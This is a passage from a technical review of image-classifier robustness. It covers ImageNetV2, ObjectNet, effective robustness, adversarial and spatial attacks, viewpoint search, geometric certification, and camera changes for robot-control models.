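On an easier measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five guesses, the best network fell from 96% on the original pictures to 90% on the new ones. That is close to the 89% that the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition scored on the original pictures.

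Overfitting to the test set doesn't seem to explain the losses. Researchers had compared their designs on the same validation pictures for years, and might have kept the ones that happened to suit those pictures. That should have made the newest networks lose the most, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with about 1.11 extra points on the new ones. Sampling error can't explain the losses either, because with 10,000 pictures it is at most about one point.

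Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and showed that a detail of data cleaning can have this effect. They made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, removed wrongly labelled pictures from all of them, and varied only how often workers had to have selected a picture. This changed average accuracy by 14 points. On ImageNetV2 itself, which matched the selection rates of the original pictures, the average network lost 11.8 points compared with the original test set. It lost 3.2 points on the set that required a selection rate of at least 70%, and gained 2.1 points on the set made from the most frequently selected pictures of each class.

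The selection rate averaged 73% for ImageNetV2 and 71% for the original pictures, so it doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people labelled the pictures. Whatever made the new pictures harder seems to affect networks more than people, who were about equally accurate on both sets in a later experiment.

The networks' scores on the two sets lie almost exactly on a line, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could come about. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a network of skill s labels a picture of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Averaging over all the pictures gives

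accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Writing this equation for the old set (1) and the new set (2) and eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

If the new pictures are harder but equally varied, u is 1 and every network drops by the same amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The measured drops are close to equal, at 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

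### ObjectNet: household objects in random poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to differ from the original ImageNet pictures, which ImageNetV2 was meant to match. People share photographs that look good, so online pictures of chairs mostly show them upright and in the usual places, and a network can learn to use the surroundings as a clue. The team paid people to photograph objects at home. A phone app randomly picked one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then drew a box on the camera view to show how to hold or place the object. Nearly 6,000 people took 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 kinds of object.

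ImageNet includes 113 of these classes. On those classes, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a pilot study, seven people asked which objects were in the scene got about 95% right.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the random rooms, angles and rotations. ResNet-152's accuracy was 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst, and the gaps were 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which exaggerates the gaps. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so chance alone would put the best room roughly ten points ahead of the worst. Accuracy on the best settings alone was nearly as high as on ImageNet, but selecting those settings exaggerates this result in the same way.

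Retraining gives better evidence that ObjectNet's pictures are hard because they vary so much. On 11 other datasets, training on eight pictures per class typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, accuracy rose by only ten points, to 39%. With 64 pictures per class, it reached 50%.

Part of the original loss in accuracy came from clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while an ObjectNet picture may show a whole kitchen counter. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only what was inside. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole pictures in the same software, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. The gain over Barbu and colleagues'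 published figures was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's results on whole pictures were lower than theirs. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people can hardly recognise. Even on generous assumptions, accuracy on ObjectNet remained at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

### How effective robustness is calculated

A network may do better on new photographs just because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, although its accuracy falls almost three times as far. Relative mCE, which is used for corrupted images, also takes accuracy on the original images into account, but it compares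 each network only with AlexNet, while Taori and colleagues use a trend across many networks.

They ran 204 networks under 213 test conditions. The conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, restyled pictures, PGD attacks and seven natural shifts. To find the trend, they used only 78 standard networks, which had learned from the usual ImageNet training set without any special method for robustness. For each shift they fitted a line

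logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here x is a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures and β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts for it on shifted ones. The logit scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Effective robustness, ρ, is the difference between the real accuracy on shifted pictures and this prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

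Take EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a very large network that also trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google. Its ordinary accuracy is 88.3%. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%, and the real loss was 7.5 points, to 80.8%. So

ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

The extra training removed about an eighth of the expected loss.

A network can also have a high ρ because its poor ordinary accuracy lowers its predicted accuracy on shifted pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore use a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a robustness method changes a network's accuracy on those pictures. A useful method should raise both ρ and relative robustness.

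The line fits some shifts much better than others. It explains practically 100% of the variation (r²) for ImageNetV2, 95% for ObjectNet and 83% for a set of frames from YouTube videos. ImageNet-A, made up of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, needs two lines. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among stronger networks each extra point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

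### Whether corruption and attack scores predict accuracy on new photographs

The results for four ResNet-50 networks show the main finding. The attacks were weak, with an ℓ∞ limit of at most 2/255, so even the standard network withstands some of them.

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet | Corruptions, average | Attacks, average | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.77 |
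| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.08 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | about 60% | +0.53 |
| Extra training on Instagram pictures | 81.2% | 54.0% | 21.4% | +1.35 |

DeepAugment distorts training pictures by disturbing the internals of an image-processing network. Combined with AugMix, it raises accuracy on corrupted pictures by 17 points, but on ImageNetV2 the combination only brings the network up to the line. Adversarial training nearly triples accuracy under attack, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 14 points and leaves the network half a point above the line.

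Taori and colleagues also measured the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic shifts and effective robustness on natural ones, leaving out the standard networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other at all.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
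|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The correlations are close to zero for new still photographs. Sampling noise may partly explain this on ImageNetV2, where most networks lie within two points of the line and a single score has a sampling error of nearly one point. But the correlations are even weaker on ObjectNet, where the losses are far larger.

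In the last two rows, which use video frames, the score instead depends on the frame that the network handles worst among about 20 neighbours that look nearly the same. This resembles an ℓp attack, which also searches among small changes, and adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average, because the adversarially trained networks were much less accurate on the ordinary frames.

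Some single corruptions correlate better with natural shifts than the average across corruptions does. Changed brightness, for example, has a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2 when the test uses saved JPEG files. But when Taori and colleagues trained a network on pictures with changed brightness, it scored slightly below the ImageNetV2 line, so developers can't rely on this correlation to choose how to train a network.

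Training on extra data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and about 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Quantity alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google pictures as EfficientNet-L2 was 0.2 points below the line. Taori and colleagues emphasise the variety of the data, but leave open when and why more data helps.

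### Drawings and sculptures

Hendrycks and a different group of colleagues disputed an early version of these findings in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They introduced the training method DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and reported that DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues added both to their tests and confirmed the result, finding that networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix were 10 to 11 points above the line for ImageNet-R.

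Adversarial training also helped. One network that combined it with internal denoising was 22.7 points above the line, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than that of the same network without these methods. Among networks with robustness methods other than adversarial training, corruption robustness correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76. One plausible reason is that drawings lack the fine texture of photographs, and both kinds of training make networks rely less on texture.

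The same DeepAugment networks did not score above the line on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Synthetic tests can therefore help a developer whose network will have to classify drawings, but the benefit doesn't extend to new photographs of ordinary objects.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can do harm when backgrounds change. Their mathematical model predicts a number from core features, which stand for the object, and spurious features, which stand for things like the background that usually accompany it. With weights θ on the features and an attack limit ε in the ℓp norm, adversarial training minimises

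L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε · ‖θ‖q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here σ² is the model's ordinary squared error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The last term penalises weights with a large ℓq norm. Under an ℓ2 attack, q is 2. Putting a weight of 1 on the object alone gives a norm of 1. Splitting the weight equally between the object and the background gives √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, so the attack does less damage. Training therefore moves some weight to the background, even though this raises the ordinary error. Under an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and the norm is the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way. Using the background then lowers the penalty only if its feature has larger values and so needs less weight.

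To test the prediction on real pictures, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones. The adversarially trained networks kept roughly the same share of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C as the standard ones did, but a smaller share on ObjectNet. One weakness of this comparison is that less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller share anyway. Without adversarial training, AlexNet keeps 78% of its accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the more accurate PNASNet keeps 87%. Another weakness is that ObjectNet changes rotations and camera angles as well as backgrounds.

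An experiment with ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, isolates the effect better. Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on backgrounds from other pictures of the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the standard network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. In the clearest case, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for a standard one. The evidence against ℓ2 training is fairly strong, but it is about even for ℓ∞ training, which most networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 boards use.

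Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations improve distribution robustness. They trained one classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained another on the result. When the background matched the object often but not nearly always, the perturbations reduced reliance on the background. When it nearly always matched, they still helped if the object was easier to recognise than the background. So far they have confirmed this only on artificial data drawn from normal distributions, so it is not yet known how often real photographs meet these conditions.

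### Where ordinary accuracy stops predicting shifted accuracy

The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy also appears well beyond ImageNet. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and plotted their accuracy on a Φ⁻¹ scale. The line explained 98% of the variation for satellite pictures taken years after the training pictures and scored on the region of the world where each model was least accurate, and 99% for CIFAR-10 pictures in simulated fog. More training, more data from the same source and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

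They also found exceptions. CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise gave a much looser relationship. The most serious exception was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images in which a model must detect breast cancer that has spread. The test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals were anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on images from the new hospital.

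*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested how common such exceptions are. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies of nine network designs pre-trained on ImageNet-type data, and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Some pairs showed the familiar rising line. In others, networks with nearly equal ordinary accuracy differed widely on the shifted pictures, or all the networks failed, or there was no visible pattern. They never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as ordinary accuracy rose.

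They then asked how much other robustness scores help predict shifted accuracy once a network's ordinary accuracy is known. For each pair of ordinary and shifted test sets, they fitted a line predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then correlated the networks' distances from that line with each score. Error under attack and error on corrupted pictures each predicted shifted accuracy fairly well on their own, but added little after this adjustment. Nearly all of their predictive value came from networks with higher ordinary accuracy also doing better under attack and on corrupted pictures.

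Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was the best predictor, and it still improved the predictions after the adjustment. A company that plans to use a network in ten hospitals would therefore learn more by testing it on images from a few hospitals left out of training than by adding noise to the images it already has.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the falling pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had missed. They retrained only the last layer of ten pre-trained networks for Camelyon17, many times each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. Relying on one hospital's staining pattern can raise a network's accuracy on that hospital's images and lower it on images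 from other hospitals.

Teney and colleagues also showed how a study can overlook this. When they plotted only the networks trained for ten passes, all together on one graph, the falling trends disappeared and left the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. They found inverse relationships to some extent in four of five further datasets. With standard training on Camelyon17, though, the networks differed little in ordinary accuracy, and the trend became obvious only with a training method that forces networks to rely on different features. For most tasks, choosing the network with the best ordinary accuracy is still a reasonable starting point, but a developer who looks only at that score can discard the version that would have worked best in a new hospital.

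### Networks trained on web pictures

Effective robustness is harder to interpret for networks trained on huge web collections. The line comes from networks trained only on ImageNet, so ImageNet's pictures were familiar to them and drawings were new. A network trained on web pictures may have seen plenty of both. The best network with extra data in the Taori study was 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R, while no network was more than about two points above it on ImageNetV2. Either the extra data taught the network to recognise objects in any style, or the data contained many drawings. Taori and colleagues asked the makers of the Instagram collection how common renditions were in it, but had no figures when they published.

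Li and colleagues later raised this problem about ImageNet-C and LAION. But pre-training on other data doesn't always change the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite pictures, but followed a different line for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

Barbu and colleagues anticipated that test pictures might leak into training collections. They published every ObjectNet picture with a one-pixel red border, which testers must remove before use, so that developers can search their training data for copies. Searching for the border won't find photographs that are only similar to the test pictures, so a collection could still contain thousands of other photographs of upside-down chairs.

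## Rotated images and moved cameras

ObjectNet changed the room, the object's pose and the camera angle together, so its results can't show how much harm a change in geometry does by itself. A program can test this by rotating or shifting an ordinary test image and changing nothing else. Researchers have also moved a simulated camera around three-dimensional objects and in front of robot arms.

### Rotations and shifts, at random and by search

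Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black fills any empty space. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu,

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv,

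where θ is the angle and δu and δv are the shifts. An attacker therefore chooses three numbers, compared with 3,072 in an ℓp attack on a CIFAR-10 picture. With so few choices, a program can search almost exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues tried five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 versions of each picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. They also measured accuracy on one random version and on the worst of ten random versions.

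| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random version | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

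Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST, where the full search reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. The search still reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% when the images had a black border wide enough that nothing was cut off, so lost corners don't explain the errors.

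Gradient attacks work well within an ℓp limit but badly here. After 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, the standard CIFAR-10 network was still 62.7% accurate, slightly more than on a single random version. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the attack gets stuck on a low peak and misses most of the errors that the full search finds.

Random rotations and shifts during training raised worst-case accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they hardly changed it and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image worked better, with worst-case accuracies of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet and almost no loss of clean accuracy. Taking a vote over several randomly altered copies of each input raised the highest worst-case accuracies to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

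### Why an ℓp limit does not cover rotation

A tiny example shows how quickly a rotation exceeds an ℓp limit. Take a picture of five by five pixels that is black (0) except for a white line (1) down the middle column, and turn it by ten degrees. Each pixel of the new picture corresponds to a point between the old pixels, so the program blends the four nearest values according to distance. The top pixel of the line is two pixels from the centre. It takes its value from a point 2 · sin 10° = 0.35 pixels to one side of the line, so its brightness falls to 0.65. The whole picture becomes:

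| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change to any single value is 0.35, or 89 brightness levels, about 11 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight. The ℓ2 distance is 0.75, also above the usual limit of 0.5, even though this picture has only 25 values.

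The effect grows with distance from the centre. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the ends of such a line are about 15 pixels out, and a small turn of θ changes the pixel values there by 15 · sin θ. This change stays below 8/255 only if θ is below about 0.12 degrees. A network with a perfect ℓ∞ score could therefore still fail on a picture turned by one degree. Softer edges allow larger turns, but few photographs would allow turns close to 30 degrees.

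### Smooth warps that people hardly notice

An attacker can also move different parts of a picture by different amounts. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv. It gives every pixel p of the new picture a small displacement (Δu, Δv) and fills the pixel with the colour found at the displaced position in the old picture. The attack then looks for the field of displacements w that minimises

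L_adv(x, w) + τ · Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. The first term falls as the network moves towards the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, and the number τ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is zero when the whole picture slides sideways, which would be a large change under an ℓp norm.

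On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled two networks with ordinary training on about 99% of pictures. It also did better than pixel attacks against adversarially trained networks:

| CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD | FGSM | C&W, a stronger pixel attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

These success rates aren't directly comparable, because the pixel attacks had to stay within a limit of eight levels, while stAdv only penalises uneven movement. Instead of setting a fixed limit, Xiao and colleagues checked that people could hardly see the changes. They showed 93 people an original picture and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped version in 47% of 2,740 judgements, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The pictures in that study were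 much larger than CIFAR-10's, so the result doesn't directly show that the warps in the table were equally hard to see.

### Shifts of a single pixel

Both attacks search for a harmful change. ImageNet-P, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measures what happens without a search. It turns each ImageNet validation picture into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of small change. In the translation sequences, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Others rotate the picture, change its scale or tilt it slightly as if the camera had moved. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

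FP = 1 / (m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)],

with i running over the sequences and j from 2 to n. For noise, where the frames don't follow from one another, the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58%, so it is much steadier than AlexNet. Its published flip rates convert to label changes on 4.8% of one-pixel shifts, 6.8% of rotation steps, 4.0% of tilts and 11.3% of changes in scale. The label therefore changes between one and two times on average as a picture slides by 30 pixels. A steady network isn't necessarily accurate, because one that always gives the same wrong answer never flips. VGG-19 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures but flips slightly less often when pictures slide.

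*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports much higher rates in a harder setting. Azulay and Weiss shrank 1,000 ImageNet pictures to about 100 pixels, placed each on a larger black background and moved it by one pixel, a shift that no person could see. The two versions of ResNet-50 they tested changed their answer for 20% and 29% of the pictures. With ordinary crops, which show objects at about the same size as in the training images, the figures were 6% and 14%.

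These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of a picture. Most such networks save computation by repeatedly discarding positions, for example by keeping only every second one. Without this step, one would expect their internal features to move with the object and a final sum over all positions to stay the same. The table follows a single feature at two neighbouring positions, using an example from Azulay and Weiss with an added row for sampling without blur.

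| Step | Feature at position 3 | Feature at position 4 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sampling | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Blur first, then keep every second value | 1 6 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Then remove values of 5 or less | 0 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 6 and 0 |

Without blurring, the feature disappears or survives depending on where it falls. The sampling theorem from signal processing requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail in a signal. Blurring removes detail too fine to meet this requirement, and the sums agree again. But networks also contain steps like the one in the last row, which suppress weak values and bring the difference back. In one network, the successive reductions multiply to a factor of 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

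Training on randomly cropped pictures makes networks insensitive to position mainly for pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are centred in close-ups. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the label for the pictures most similar to the training set, but changed it almost 30% of the time for the least similar. Networks with built-in blurring still changed their answer for about 15% of small pictures on a black background. A CIFAR-10 network that kept every position was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as a similar network that didn't, but this method takes a great deal of computation for large pictures. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks are still sensitive to small, realistic transformations.

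### New viewpoints of solid objects

Moving a camera around an object can reveal sides that rotating a flat picture can't, such as the back of a chair. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for camera positions from which a network misjudges a solid object. They represented each object by a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that learns an object's shape and colours from pictures and can then draw it from new angles. Six numbers describe the camera, v = (yaw, pitch, roll, Δx, Δy, Δz), and R(v) is the resulting picture.

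Nobody can place a real camera at an exact point, so ViewFool looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p(v) to maximise

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p).

The first term is the network's average loss on viewpoints sampled from p. H is the entropy of p, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. The search needs only the network's outputs. Calculating gradients through the rendering process would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory for one 400 by 400 image.

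Dong and colleagues tested 100 detailed computer models of objects from ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 labelled 80.7% of ordinary views correctly. When both the camera's position and its angle could vary, the attack had these success rates:

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the permitted range | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Drawn from the optimised distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
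| Centre of that distribution, picture of the original object | 91% | 88% |

The last row is a check that the attack doesn't merely exploit flaws in the NeRF's rendered images. Without the entropy term, these rates fell to 87% and 77%, so looking for a broad region helped. Angle mattered more than position, since changing position alone fooled ResNet-50 on only 46% of the original objects. Dong and colleagues limited the permitted range to keep the objects recognisable to people, but it was still wide, with a full circle of yaw and some steep views.

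They then collected adversarial viewpoints into a fixed dataset, ImageNet-V, and tested 40 classifiers on it, including some trained with adversarial training, AugMix or DeepAugment. Accuracy fell significantly. Because the viewpoints were chosen to be hard, the scores don't estimate accuracy from an ordinary new angle. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a larger set, ImageNet-V+. They also trained classifiers on adversarial viewpoints, which made them significantly more robust to changes of viewpoint.

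### What a geometric certificate can prove

A grid search over rotation angles can miss a harmful rotation that lies between two of the angles it tests. Formal verification covers every angle in a range, so it can prove that, for example, no rotation of a given picture by up to five degrees changes the label.

This is harder than proving robustness within an ℓp limit, because pixel values change in complicated ways as a picture turns. In the five-by-five example, turning the picture by up to ten degrees can give the pixel at the top of the line any value from 0.65 to 1, and other pixels have their own ranges. A verifier that lets every pixel vary independently within its range must also cover many pictures that no rotation could produce, so it may fail to certify a network that is safe. The method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*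 (2024) encloses the possible pictures more tightly by using short straight segments to approximate how the pixel values change.

Speed has been the other obstacle. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They were also the first to verify the geometric robustness of a network for autonomous driving. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, introduced an open-source tool that is more precise and efficient than earlier methods for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. Such proofs cover only the images checked and the transformation as mathematically defined, so a certificate for rotating a flat picture gives no guarantee about a camera that moves around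 the object.

### Robot arms with a moved camera

Moving the camera can matter a lot to current robot-control networks. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the best succeed in more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the task conditions in seven ways and tested ten models.

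The camera tests moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or re-aimed it by 2 to 10 degrees. Other tests changed the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality, the object layout or the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates for three of the models and the average loss for all ten, calculated from the published results.

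| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average loss in points, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | – |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 62 |
| Starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 60 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 30 |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 25 |
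| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 23 |

Four of the ten models belong to the OpenVLA-OFT family, so the averages partly reflect one design. OpenVLA-OFT also benefits from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the test leaves in place. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of tasks when the outside camera moved.

The models largely ignored their instructions, so the modest loss from rewording them is not evidence of robustness. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the models' success rates fell almost to zero, and the models usually reached for the original object.

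In tests with pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the two changes had independent effects. For example, if one change preserves 60% of a model's successes and another preserves 80%, independent effects would leave 48%.

Fei and colleagues selected the published benchmark's 10,030 tasks from 14,000 candidates by removing those that all or most models solved and balancing the rest. They also retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The new training runs included changed viewpoints, some only five degrees from those in the test, but no changed starting poses. Models can therefore learn to handle a planned range of viewpoints, but these results give little reason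 to expect robustness to changes left out of training.

Newer models have much higher overall scores, but several still do badly when the camera moves. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses, but 60.9% with changed cameras. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1% under sensor noise, the highest in its comparison, but only 9.8% under camera changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) reached 85.1% overall without training on the altered conditions, and its largest gain over its baseline was on camera changes. According to *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), geometric changes are hard because they alter the link between the model's visual input and how it must move. For example, reaching for the same cup from a different starting pose can require quite different commands, while dimming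 the light doesn't change the correct movement.

Training on several views can remove most of the performance loss caused by camera changes. In the simulated tests in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained with one camera succeeded in 91.1% of standard tasks but only 16.8% of tasks with changed cameras. Adding pictures from other cameras to the training data raised success with changed cameras to 74.7% but lowered success on standard tasks to 78.7%. The best method showed the model the same moment from two cameras and trained it to choose the same action for both. It succeeded in 94.2% of standard tasks and 87.2% of tasks with changed cameras.

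### Random poses compared with worst-case poses

For accidental misalignment, the relevant figures are those for random rotations and shifts. The lowest figures in these studies come from a grid search, which chooses a new angle and shift for every picture. No single camera position could produce them, because a roadside camera knocked by a lorry views everything from the same wrong angle. Real cameras also rarely sit at the exact angle that a search would pick.

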